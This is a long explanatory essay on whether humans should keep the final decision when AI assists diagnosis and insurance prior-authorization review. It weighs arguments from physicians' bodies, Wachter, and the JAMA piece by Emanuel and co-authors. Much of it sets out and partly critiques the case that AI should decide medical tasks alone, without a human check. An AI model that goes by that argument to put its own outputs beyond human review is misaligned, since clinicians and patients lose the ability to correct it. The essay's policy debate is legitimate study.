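# Should a Human Make the Final Decision When AI Assists Diagnosis and Health Insurance Claims?

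## What is being decided, and what a final human decision means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in two decisions that determine what care a patient gets. Clinicians use it to help diagnose patients and choose treatments, and health insurers use it to help decide whether to pay. Medical bodies and many laws still reserve the final decision for a person. As AI systems become faster than people, and more accurate on some tasks, physicians, insurers, regulators and researchers disagree about whether that should change.

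The insurance half of the dispute is mostly American. Insurers in the United States commonly require prior authorization, which means the clinic must get the insurer's approval before a treatment for the insurer to pay for it. A claim, strictly speaking, is the bill the insurer receives afterwards. Insurers use AI for both, but most of the argument concerns prior authorization, because a refusal at that stage can prevent care.

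### One patient, two processes

For three weeks, a hypothetical 67-year-old patient has felt tightness in her chest when she climbs stairs. Her doctor first asks when the feeling comes, how long it lasts and whether her parents had heart disease. Even at this stage, AI can draft the note of the visit or estimate from her record how likely she is to have a heart condition. The doctor then orders the first tests, perhaps a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, a blood test and a chest X-ray. Software can read the X-ray and mark an area that looks abnormal.

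Next the doctor has to choose between explanations. Narrowed heart arteries would fit, but so would acid reflux or a strained muscle. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can read records and converse. It can take the history and the results and return a ranked list of diagnoses, or propose a plan. Suppose the doctor decides that narrowed arteries are the most likely cause, prescribes a medicine and orders a CT scan of the heart to see how bad the narrowing is.

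The scan needs the insurer's approval. The *Prior Authorization White Paper* (2025) from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, lists CT and MRI scans among the typical cases and divides the process into submission, review, decision and appeal. The clinic submits a request with her records. The insurer checks that she is a member and that this scan requires authorization, then compares her case with its clinical guidelines and policies. These might require a simpler test first, or a written description of her symptoms.

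AI can do much of this work. In a survey by the same regulators, NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, insurers described tools that extract patient details from a chart and match them to the request, tools that check whether records meet clinical criteria, and tools that show a clinician the relevant passages. One insurer described a model that could approve a request automatically or send it for ordinary human review, but could not deny it.

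Insurers differ in how they handle a request that goes to a person. Kaiser Permanente's *Prior authorization reviews* page for clinicians in Washington state describes two levels of review. A clinical specialist first checks the request against the criteria and the medical records. If the specialist cannot approve it, it goes to a physician, pharmacist or psychiatrist, who may consult the requesting doctor and can deny the request. After a denial, the patient gets a written notice with the reason, the criteria used and instructions for an appeal. An appeal goes first to the insurer and then, typically, to an external reviewer. Doctors and patients can use AI to draft the appeal.

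Under a federal rule whose main provisions took effect in 2026, Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that provide Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65) must answer urgent prior authorization requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven calendar days (Advisory Board, 2026). The same limits apply to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that the plans refused 7.7% of that year's requests in full or in part, and that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals. For 2025, Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* gives KFF's newer denial rates: 12% in Medicare Advantage, 14% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 18% in plans that people buy on the Affordable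 Care Act marketplaces. KFF drew those rates from a different set of disclosures, so the difference between 7.7% and 12% is not reliable evidence of a trend.

Few cases reach a doctor at the insurer. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) describes a first review that is generally automated, followed by office staff and nurses, and then a medical director. For each case that reaches the medical director, insurers pay hundreds to thousands of claims without needing to review them. Doctors at insurers do not normally weigh every request personally, so it would be a mistake to measure AI against that standard.

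### Speeding a step, or making the decision

Many of the uses above speed up a step without changing who decides. Software that finds the test results in forty faxed pages saves a nurse some reading, but the nurse still decides. With one added instruction, to approve whenever the record meets every criterion, the same software makes the decision. The clinic may notice only a quicker answer.

A summary leaves things out, so a reviewer who reads only the summary is judging the facts that the software selected. The reviewer still makes the decision, but the software may have influenced it more than the reviewer realizes.

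It helps to separate three arrangements.

- AI advises and a human decides. A radiologist sees the software's mark on the X-ray and writes her own report. In the clinic this is hybrid care: a clinician decides with AI advice at hand.
- AI decides and a human can intervene. The output takes effect unless somebody stops it, as it would if software cleared X-rays as normal while a radiologist watched the results and could call any of them back.
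- AI decides alone. Nobody is in a position to stop the individual decision before it takes effect. An instant approval of the CT request, which no employee ever looks at, belongs here.

From here on, "autonomous" describes an AI system whose output takes effect without a person approving that case. This includes a system whose human supervisor could step in but usually does not. Finer scales of autonomy exist, but three levels are enough to follow the main dispute.

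A single process can also mix the arrangements. The insurer's model could approve requests by itself, but only people could deny them. This is convenient for patients whose scans are approved at once. But the model also selects which patients face a possible refusal, so it has some influence over denials.

### Examining a case and signing it off

A "human in the loop" often means only that somebody reviews or approves the AI output, however briefly, before anyone acts on it. A final human decision-maker must also make their own judgement on the particular case before the diagnosis, treatment or coverage decision takes effect. Both arrangements involve a person, so knowing that a person took part does not tell us which one was in force.

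Imagine two reviewers who see the same message on the screen, that the request for the CT scan does not meet the criteria because the patient has had no exercise test. The first opens the record, finds that she has a bad knee and cannot use a treadmill, and approves the scan. That is an override, a human decision that replaces the AI's output with a different one. The second reviewer clicks to confirm and moves on. Both were in the loop, and both left a name on the file. Only the first made the decision in any sense that could help the patient. (Agreement with the AI is not in itself a sign of inattention, of course. A reviewer may read the whole record and find that the software was right.)

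One insurer told the regulators in the NAIC survey that it could use tools that time staff decisions to detect possible automation bias. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence or one's own judgement should have led to a different conclusion. Time is a crude measure, but a reviewer who confirms a denial in a few seconds has probably not read the chart.

A reviewer's competence matters as well as their attention. According to NAIC, doctors complain that they sometimes have to argue with reviewers who have never treated the condition, who come from another specialty or who are not physicians. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) says that human review is prominent in many policy discussions about AI, yet it is often unclear who the reviewers are and what means they have to override the system.

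### Why a coverage decision differs from a diagnosis

A diagnosis is a judgment about a fact, such as whether a patient's arteries are narrow. A CT scan or the course of her illness will usually show whether the doctor was right. Researchers can therefore score both doctors and AI on their accuracy, though this is often harder than it sounds.

A coverage decision applies a contract, and the central test is usually medical necessity, meaning whether a treatment is appropriate for the patient's condition and therefore covered. *Prior Authorization FAQs*, from the insurers' trade association AHIP, describes a medically necessary service as, roughly, one that a provider using clinical judgement would give a patient to prevent, evaluate, diagnose or treat a condition, with criteria that may vary by plan. NAIC notes that insurers define medical necessity differently for the same service, that some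 do not publish the clinical criteria behind their definition, and that insurers also consider whether a service is the most cost-effective way to treat the patient. Two insurers could therefore give our patient opposite answers while each applied its own contract correctly. Medicare Advantage plans have less latitude because federal rules forbid them to be more restrictive than traditional Medicare.

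The contractual question includes a medical one, which is why insurers employ doctors and nurses to review requests. These reviewers work from a file, while the treating doctor can examine the patient, ask her another question or see her again next week.

The reviewer's employer may also gain financially from a refusal, because an insurer that refuses the scan does not pay for it. Cost containment is an open aim of prior authorization. Milliman, an actuarial firm, estimated in 2023 that commercial premiums could rise by $43 billion to $63 billion a year without prior authorization. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, paid for that estimate, so it deserves some caution, but somebody does pay for unnecessary scans. Clinicians have financial interests too, since a clinic that earns a fee for each service gains by ordering more services. Insurers also point out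 that their checks can protect patients, and NAIC cites cases of cancer treatment given to people who may not have had cancer.

Still, the difference affects what we can expect a human reviewer to do. In diagnosis, the clinician and the patient mostly both want a correct answer, and the worry is whether the clinician will spot the AI's mistakes. In coverage decisions, another worry is that the reviewer may spot a mistake but have little reason to correct it. So evidence that human review works in one setting is weak evidence that it works in the other.

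### How widely physicians and insurers use AI

The most quoted figure for AI use among physicians is 81%, from a survey of 1,692 physicians that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' body, ran in January and February 2026. The AMA press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* presents 81% as the share who use AI in their practices, but the chart in AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) labels it "awareness or use". The figure combines the 72% who had built at least one AI application into their practice with the 9% who were unsure which ones their practice offered.

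Even 72% overstates how often AI contributes to a diagnosis. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%. Only 17% used AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. KFF cites surveys in which roughly half of physicians use OpenEvidence, a free AI tool that supports clinical decisions. The most likely explanation for the gap between that figure and the 39% for research summaries is that the surveys reached different doctors and used different wording. A doctor who looks up a guideline with such a tool may also be trying to reach a diagnosis, which the AMA's categories might not capture.

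The best figures for insurers are older. Sixteen states required large health insurers to answer the NAIC survey between October 2024 and January 2025, and 78 of the 93 companies, or 84%, said they used AI. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), the regulators' own summary, shows that the survey defined AI broadly enough to include generalized linear models, a standard statistical method that insurers used long before AI in medicine became a concern.

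Of the 76 companies that sold individual policies, 29 had AI in live use to review prior authorization requests for possible approval, and 4 for possible denial. These counts are approximate, because only 18 companies reported live use of AI when a separate question asked about prior authorization as a whole. The regulators also asked what share of each company's AI algorithms ran with no human intervention. Of 84 answers, 54 were zero, 21 were 5%, and only three were 20% or higher.

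On the face of it, insurers rarely let AI decide alone. I would not lean on this too hard, were it not for the fact that

 the states had agreed not to use the answers to judge whether a company was obeying the law, which removed one motive for shading them. Even so, a share of algorithms is not a share of decisions, and one algorithm that approves requests may handle more cases than all of a company's others together. One insurer objected to the wording on just this ground: "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?" The survey also covered individual, employer and student plans, so it gives no figure for Medicare Advantage.

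The numbers have probably risen since. In the same survey, companies said they planned to bring more AI into prior authorization within one to three years. In January 2026 the federal government also began a trial in six states that uses technology such as AI to run prior authorization for selected services in traditional Medicare, according to KFF.

### The three positions

Some hold that a human must make the final decision in every case, with AI as an aid. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, takes a similar view and wants AI to "enhance—not replace" physicians. Others hold that AI should decide alone wherever it does better than people, because a human check would slow the decision or make it worse. A third group would grant authority task by task, letting AI decide alone only where good evidence supports its use for that task and leaving the rest to people.

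## The case for keeping the final decision with a human

The American College of Physicians (ACP), the professional body for internal-medicine doctors in the United States, argues that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and his co-authors Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla quote that line at the start of *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece published in the journal *JAMA* in August 2026. They disagree with the ACP and predict that AI working alone will give better care than doctors who use AI.

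In the same week, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society released a framework on the physician's role. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the framework's drafters expect individual tasks to change but regard the physician's responsibilities, which include human connection, clinical judgement and stewardship of the technology, as "remarkably stable". The AMA's John Whyte told Owens that physicians have to be in the loop "as it is today", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Many people would say no at present. But someone with chest pain mainly wants to survive, so the answer should depend on whether physicians or LLMs treat chest pain better, and in asking the question Whyte assumes that physicians do.

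Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard defend a narrower position in a commentary for *Annals of Internal Medicine* (October 2026). According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or beat doctors at making diagnoses from written cases and electronic records, but they reserve treatment decisions for clinicians. In the case of the 67-year-old with the tight chest, they could accept software concluding that her arteries are narrow, so long as a clinician works out with her what to do about it, whereas the ACP's wording would leave both steps to a doctor.

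Defenders of these views tend not to distinguish between three arguments: a second judge catches errors, the right treatment depends on what the patient values and will accept, and someone has to accept the risk and answer for the outcome. An AI more accurate than any doctor would eventually defeat the first argument, but its accuracy alone would not defeat the other two.

### A second judge catches errors

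If software misses a small abnormality on a patient's chest X-ray, a radiologist who looks at the same image may see it. Human review is worth having only if the AI makes mistakes and the human doesn't make all the same ones. When the two disagree, the human must also be right often enough for overrides to do more good than harm. People easily forget this last condition because they retell cases where a human caught an error but usually don't notice when a human overrode a correct answer.

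*AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet* (Hiltzik, 2026) describes what happened when Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, gave ChatGPT ten years of health data from his Apple Watch. It gave him such a dire warning about his heart that he went to his cardiologist, who told him he was in excellent health. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who calls himself an AI optimist, reviewed the data and found the warning "baseless". The mistake led to an unnecessary appointment and perhaps some worry, but it could have done more harm if the software had been able to start treatment. The case concerns one man and a consumer chatbot, so it is poor evidence about the systems that hospitals use, but it illustrates how a human reviewer can catch an AI's mistake before it leads to treatment.

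Whether the second judge helps overall is a matter of arithmetic. Imagine an AI that gets 100 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer who corrects half of its mistakes but also overturns 2% of its correct answers. She removes 50 errors and adds 18, which leaves 68. Now replace the AI with a better one that gets only 20 cases wrong. The same reviewer removes 10 errors and adds about 20, and patients would do better without her. In general she helps only while

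e × c > (1 − e) × w

where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that she corrects and w is the share of its correct answers that she spoils. For this imaginary reviewer the break-even point is an AI error rate of a little under 4%.

So the argument can still hold if AI becomes more accurate than doctors. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can improve on its decisions if she makes different mistakes and knows when to trust her own judgment. But as the AI improves, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that she might wrongly change. Researchers can only find the real values of c and w through trials.

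Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave triage notes from 76 real emergency cases in Boston to o1-preview, an OpenAI model now well out of date. The model reached the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for two attending doctors. The study compared AI with only two doctors, which is a small sample, and did not test what would happen if those doctors checked the AI's answers.

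Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, believes that the best care will come from doctors aided by AI. In his book *A Giant Leap*, he rated diagnosis as high in risk and low in feasibility for AI. But by September 2026, he had conceded to his critics in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) that AI would ultimately learn to extract an accurate picture of the problem from a messy real case, a skill that many doctors had until recently considered distinctly human.

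According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Whyte objects that many of the studies behind the *JAMA* piece are simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that some do not support its conclusion. Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast concerns the next four years. Whyte's objection to the evidence so far is fair, but better trials could resolve it, so anyone who defends human decisions purely as a safeguard against error should be prepared to change their mind.

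### The right treatment depends on the patient

Greater accuracy helps less where medicine offers no single correct answer. *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*, an NDTV article by a doctor and medical educator, describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing cancer confined to the prostate. Each can have surgery or radiation now and risk urinary incontinence and sexual side effects. The usual alternative for such a tumour is to monitor it and treat it only if it grows. One man may find it unbearable to live with an untreated cancer, while the other may dread incontinence more, so the right choice for each depends on preferences that even a perfect reading of the biopsy would not reveal.

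Parsons and Rodman add that guidelines and trials reflect the populations researchers studied. Real patients often have several illnesses at once, little money or help at home, or aims that differ from what the trial measured. In their view, good doctors often depart from the technically correct answer for these reasons.

Few people would dispute that several reasonable options often remain after a diagnosis, and that the best one depends on the patient's priorities and circumstances. But the argument for leaving the final decision to a human also assumes that a human clinician is better placed than an AI to learn those priorities and fit a plan to them, which is much less certain.

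Doctors often miss circumstances in a patient's life that should change the treatment. Sensible Medicine's *When Evidence Fails Context* recounts a study in which trained actors carrying audio recorders visited physicians across Chicago. One played a man whose asthma had got worse because he could no longer afford his inhaler, and who mentioned in passing that he had lost his job. The right response was to ask about the job loss and prescribe something cheaper. Only about one in five clinicians provided the right care. One said he was sorry to hear it and then asked about allergies. Appointments of 10 to 15 minutes explain part of this, and a later study found that doctors improved when they received feedback on recorded visits. But a defence of human judgement still has to compare AI with doctors as they usually practise, rather than with an attentive doctor who has an hour to spare.

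Doctors also bring their own preferences. Whitaker (2026), in *How we respond to medicine shapes how medicine responds to us*, describes the work of Jerome Groopman and Pamela Hartzband, physicians who interviewed patients about how they make medical choices. Patients differ in whether they want everything done at once or prefer to wait, whether they favour technology or natural remedies, and how much faith they have in treatment at all. Doctors vary in the same ways, and Groopman leans towards intervention while Hartzband leans against it. A patient might therefore get a different plan from each of them, for reasons that have little to do with the patient.

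If the patient's values settle the matter, the patient has the best claim to the final decision, and it does not follow that a doctor must make it. A patient could in principle discuss the options with an AI and then choose. John Lantos, a paediatrician and bioethicist, wrote of his own illness that his doctors were excellent at high-tech treatment, but that chatbots were better at helping him understand what was going on. He is only one patient, and an unusually well-informed one. Still, his experience suggests that the argument for a doctor making the decision holds against an AI that is merely better at diagnosis, but would be weaker against one that was also good at getting patients to talk about what matters to them.

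### Someone must answer for the outcome

Parsons and Rodman put most weight on accountability. They argue that a clinician owns "the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answers for the decision afterwards. Even well-made decisions will harm some patients. If our patient's doctor chooses medicine over a procedure and she has a heart attack a month later, she or her family can ask that doctor why, and the doctor has to answer to them.

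One argument for leaving the final decision to a human is about incentives. Parsons and Rodman say that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and that one who expects to see the patient again thinks about which choices will preserve the relationship if things go badly. This argument rests on a prediction that having a stake leads to better decisions, which evidence could disprove. If patients were reliably happier with the choices of an AI that had no stake, quality of care would no longer be a reason to want a decision-maker who has one.

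The other argument is that patients are morally owed a person who made the decision, can explain it and will accept blame for it, however accurate AI becomes. This is the most durable part of the case, because gains in accuracy don't weaken it. But it assumes that an AI cannot itself be answerable, and that the company or hospital behind the AI would be a poor substitute. Philosophers and lawyers dispute how much of this is true.

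Parsons and Rodman also write that ownership is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who only clicks to confirm an AI's plan would not meet this condition. Lantos warns of this outcome in *The Lost Aura of the Doctor in the Age of AI*, in which doctors supervise autonomous systems and keep responsibility but give up autonomy. Anyone who relies on accountability must therefore also defend giving doctors time to think about each case.

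Most of what Parsons and Rodman say about relationships and personal risk does not apply to insurance, because the insurer's reviewer has usually never met the patient, does not expect to see her again and is applying a contract. A reviewer can still catch an error in the software's reading of the file. A reviewer can also be required to sign the reasons for a denial, which is a weaker form of accountability but would be of some use to a patient who wants to appeal.

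### The doorman, and a reply

Wachter also defends the doctor's role with a story about a doorman from *Alchemy*, a book by the advertising executive Rory Sutherland. Infostart's *A portás, akit nem lett volna szabad kirúgni* (2026) retells it. A hotel manager calculates that a revolving door would cost less than the doorman, and replaces him. Then bookings fall. The manager's calculation had left out that the doorman also greeted guests by name, found them taxis and recommended restaurants.

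In *On Straw Men and Doormen* (August 2026), his response to the *JAMA* piece, Wachter applied this to physicians. He observed that automatic doors did not get rid of doormen, who still take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints in luxury buildings. Physicians likewise do more than diagnose and prescribe, such as breaking bad news and helping people make decisions. He granted his opponents' main premise, that AI will often beat doctors when given a well-chosen set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in its way.

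Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in September, in a text published on Wachter's own site. They wrote that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone, whereas physicians make deadly mistakes. They cited studies that found doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions receive prescriptions for drugs inappropriate for their age. They compared a physician in the loop to a human driver in a car with automatic safety features. By their account, such drivers still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

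The reply identifies a real weakness in the analogy, since a hotel that keeps its doorman loses only his wages. But the figures are not enough to support Emanuel and Baker-Butler's argument. They count doctors' errors, and most wrong diagnoses are not fatal. The argument depends on how many more patients would be harmed under doctors who use AI than under AI alone, which cannot be worked out from a total of doctors' errors. The comparison with Waymo assumes that autonomous medicine would show a similar advantage, which is the point in dispute. Wachter called their argument too techno-optimistic and said it gave short shrift to everything else that physicians bring, but he did not quantify the value of those things either.

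Even if Wachter is right, his analogy may support less than the ACP and the AMA want. The doorman in the luxury building kept his job after the door became automatic. Similarly, a hospital could employ doctors to comfort patients and explain things to them while AI made the decisions. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, the oncologist Vinay Prasad agrees that patients will always need human comfort, but asks how often it has to come from a board-certified oncologist rather than a nurse or a palliative care doctor.

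The doorman example supports a final human decision only if the invisible work changes the decision, which it sometimes does. In *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine*, Chida (2026) recalls seeing a woman with abdominal pain and constipation when she was a medical student. Chida suspected irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor asked the same questions, then noticed that the woman was looking at the floor and gently told her that she seemed worried. The woman's sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer. The likely diagnosis stayed the same, but the conversation turned to the woman's fears and to her own future cancer screening, for which a sister's cancer matters a good deal. Software could have asked a routine question about family history, which might have brought out the same fact, but it is less clear whether software would have noticed how frightened she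 was.

In *A Giant Leap*, Wachter expects people to pay for a top tier of medicine in which AI assists doctors, with AI-only care as the "economy class". If he is right, many patients will have no human decision-maker, contrary to the principle that every patient should have one.

### What patients and clinicians want

In interviews, patients mostly favour keeping a person involved, though the studies are small. For *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (2025), Alves, Alhussein and colleagues held online workshops with 11 people who had Parkinson disease, six health professionals, and a few technical and ethics experts. Human oversight was one of five main themes, and participants regarded human review as essential. The researchers recruited people who already had a basic understanding of AI, largely through one patient's contacts, and they acknowledge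 that this may have attracted people with a strong interest in the subject.

Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, collected interviews and long questionnaires from 20 people in the United Kingdom, 17 of whom said they belonged to at least one minority or marginalised group. Participants were cautiously optimistic about medical AI, but all had worries, including loss of autonomy, alienation and lower standards of care, and they looked mainly to regulators to address these. The researchers gave them the example of DAISY, an emergency-department triage system whose findings a practitioner approves, amends or rejects. Participants who had DAISY in mind were picturing AI with a human check, so their answers are little evidence of whether they would accept AI without one. A study of 20 people also cannot establish how much accuracy patients would give up to keep a doctor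 in charge.

Clinicians disagree. Prasad describes physicians' online response to the *JAMA* piece as fierce, and says he had not seen doctors so angry since people started calling them "providers". Others are closer to Emanuel. Kolata's February 2026 *New York Times* article, *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, quotes a Dr Krumholz, who thinks AI already outpaces physicians at reasoning and diagnosis, and who co-founded two start-ups that use AI to interpret medical data. A Dr Chen, who has no such ties to AI companies, told Kolata that he and many of his colleagues now have to ask when it will be time to "get out of the way".

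## The case for letting AI decide alone where it does better

The *JAMA* opinion piece *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which angered many physicians, argues that for some medical tasks a doctor's involvement will soon make care worse. Ezekiel Emanuel, who wrote it with three others, did not always think so. In the 2010s the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla used to tell him at conferences that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035, and Emanuel would answer that this was nonsense because doctors' work is too complex. According to TecnoAndroid, he reconsidered about a year before the piece appeared, after Robert Wachter sent him *A Giant Leap*. He asked Khosla to help him check how good AI had become, and Khosla brought in his son Neal, who runs Curai Health, an online clinic that treats patients with AI. The fourth author, Abe Baker-Butler, is a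 research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania. They reviewed studies published since January 2024, to include recent models.

### The argument in four steps

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI already rivals or beats licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from the patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing the treatment that guidelines recommend, and managing chronic diseases.
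2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skill.
3. Where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, adding a human to correct it lowers performance.
4. So, for those tasks, a rule that a human must make the decision will harm patients.

The fourth step follows from the others, and the article nearly states it. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) quotes the sentence "as AI improves, having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care".

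The article supports its first premise with comparisons such as one in which physicians judged AMIE, a Google system, better than doctors at questioning actors who played patients. It bases its third premise largely on a 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 106 experiments with human-AI teams, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

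The third premise applies only where AI is *consistently* better than physicians, but the first premise is only that AI "rivals or outperforms" them. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which is a prediction. Together, the three premises support the conclusion that requiring a human to make the decision will become harmful, not that it already is.

### How a second opinion can make things worse

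Emanuel explained the third premise to Southwick by saying that doctors who correct an AI that is right 99.9% of the time can also introduce errors, and that their corrections become more likely to be mistakes as the AI improves. Most people find this premise hard to believe because it seems that a doctor who checks the AI's work can only add information.

If an AI is wrong in about one in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who caught every mistake would still do net harm by overturning more than about one in 1,000 of its correct answers, and hardly any reviewers overturn so few.

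But Emanuel's 99.9% is an illustration, and the article's own evidence shows much lower accuracy. In one test it cites, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. At that accuracy, a reviewer who fixed only a tenth of the wrong answers would help as long as she changed fewer than about one in 15 of the correct answers to wrong ones. It is uncertain whether doctors could do even that, because a group of internists who worked on 302 of the same cases ranked the correct diagnosis first only 15.9% of the time. Still, AI's accuracy on hard cases leaves a good deal of room for human help.

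The article also gives a psychological reason to expect people to overrule AI when they shouldn't. About 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and overrule a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

In chess, the program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers. This shows that a human partner can go from useful to harmful within a couple of decades. Chess is a weaker guide to medicine, because both players can see the whole board, while a doctor may know something that never reached the software, such as a bad knee that keeps a patient off a treadmill.

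### A forecast with several hedges

The main prediction, as Owens quotes it, is that superior autonomous AI "will likely be ready to be deployed" in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Being ready for deployment does not mean being in use. Emanuel told Southwick that widespread use would first require settling regulation, liability and payment, and that no arrangements for these existed yet. When he and Baker-Butler restated the forecast in September, the title was narrower. *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (Emanuel, 2026) refers only to "some" tasks and omits "maybe many".

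The forecast also covers only cognitive work, not physical work such as surgery, colonoscopy and delivering babies, which current robots cannot do unaided. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the article also makes an exception for radiology, where it accepts that humans and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

Axios' *The big picture* (2018), a report on Khosla's earlier claim that algorithms would replace 80% of what doctors do, said that algorithms could already diagnose diseases from scans better than human radiologists and might take over the whole specialty. Eight years later, Khosla's own article lists radiology as the exception where the human should stay. This misjudgement suggests that good results on test images are a poor guide to when a specialty will change. It doesn't show that the 2030 date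 is wrong, because the 2018 report came before LLMs, which have improved much faster than most people expected.

### Rules against unaided judgement

The idea that a formula can judge better than an expert is much older than LLMs. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about twenty studies that compared the two on predictions such as whether a student would do well in training, a prisoner on parole would reoffend, or a psychiatric patient would improve. Clinicians weighed the facts of each case in their heads, while the formula combined them using fixed weights that researchers had worked out from earlier cases with known outcomes. In all but one of the studies, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

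William Grove and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, in 2000. They pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experienced clinicians did not close the gap. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which counts against the view that talking to the patient gives doctors an edge.

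The usual explanation is that a formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, while a clinician might worry about a high cholesterol reading on Monday and overlook it on Friday afternoon. Also, few people are good at combining a dozen facts at once.

Given these findings, a doctor who claims that her judgement beats a well-tested formula should have to show it, since the record of such claims is poor. But the findings support only part of the *JAMA* argument. Grove's team compared formulas with unaided clinicians, so the results bear on the first premise but don't show what happens when a clinician sees the formula's answer and can change it. In many of the studies, formulas and clinicians tied, and where accuracy is equal, other considerations can reasonably decide who does the job. Somebody also had to gather the facts before any formula could combine them.

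An LLM is also a different kind of tool from Meehl's formulas. Those had a handful of inputs and gave the same output for the same case, whereas an LLM reads free text and may give a different answer when somebody rephrases the question. It can take in far more of the patient's story, but it loses some of the consistency that made simple formulas hard to beat. (Meehl himself accepted that a clinician should overrule a formula on learning a rare, decisive fact that it leaves out.)

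Two insurance reviewers who apply the same policy to the same file should reach the same answer, and software could make that more likely. But if the policy's criterion is bad, consistent software will refuse everyone who doesn't meet it, including patients for whom a sympathetic reviewer would have made an exception.

### Doctors as they are

Much of the case for autonomous AI rests on how often medicine goes wrong now. The figure of 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, which Emanuel and Baker-Butler used against Wachter, comes from *The Frequency of Diagnostic Errors in Outpatient Care* (2014), by Hardeep Singh, Ashley Meyer and Eric Thomas. They estimated it by extrapolating to all American adults from three earlier studies, one of patients who returned unexpectedly after a primary care visit and two of missed signs of colorectal and lung cancer. The resulting error rate was about 5%, or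 roughly 12 million adults a year, in care outside hospitals. They estimated that about half of the errors could be harmful.

Singh and his colleagues defined an error as a missed opportunity to make a correct *or timely* diagnosis, so some of the 12 million got the right diagnosis late, in some cases because nobody followed up an abnormal test. A reminder system would prevent some of those errors without making any decisions. "Wrong diagnosis" is therefore a loose description, and we can't tell from the number how many errors an autonomous AI would avoid. Emanuel was more careful when he told Southwick that doctors misdiagnose patients at a high rate, "but we don't know exactly how high".

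Even a rough figure is enough to show that the alternative to AI is a clinician who also makes mistakes. Suppose that AI gets 6 diagnoses in 100 wrong and that doctors get 10 wrong on the same cases. A hospital that rejects the AI because of its 6 errors accepts 4 more errors per 100 cases, but these are easy to miss because doctors' errors are a familiar part of medicine. Emanuel expects this reaction, saying that people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine". That may well be true, and hospitals will have to take it into account, but a mistake does the patient no less harm when a doctor makes it.

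The total number of errors doesn't show how serious they are. If the AI's 6 mistakes are missed heart attacks and the doctors' 10 are mostly harmless delays, patients are better off with the doctors. A popular model could also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, harming patients well beyond the reach of any one doctor.

A fair comparison measures AI against doctors as they normally work, neither idealized nor deprived of their usual help. In one study that the *JAMA* piece cites, a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, and its tests cost less ($2,396 a case against $2,963, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026)). But the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which doctors normally use.

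### Waiting, and having no doctor

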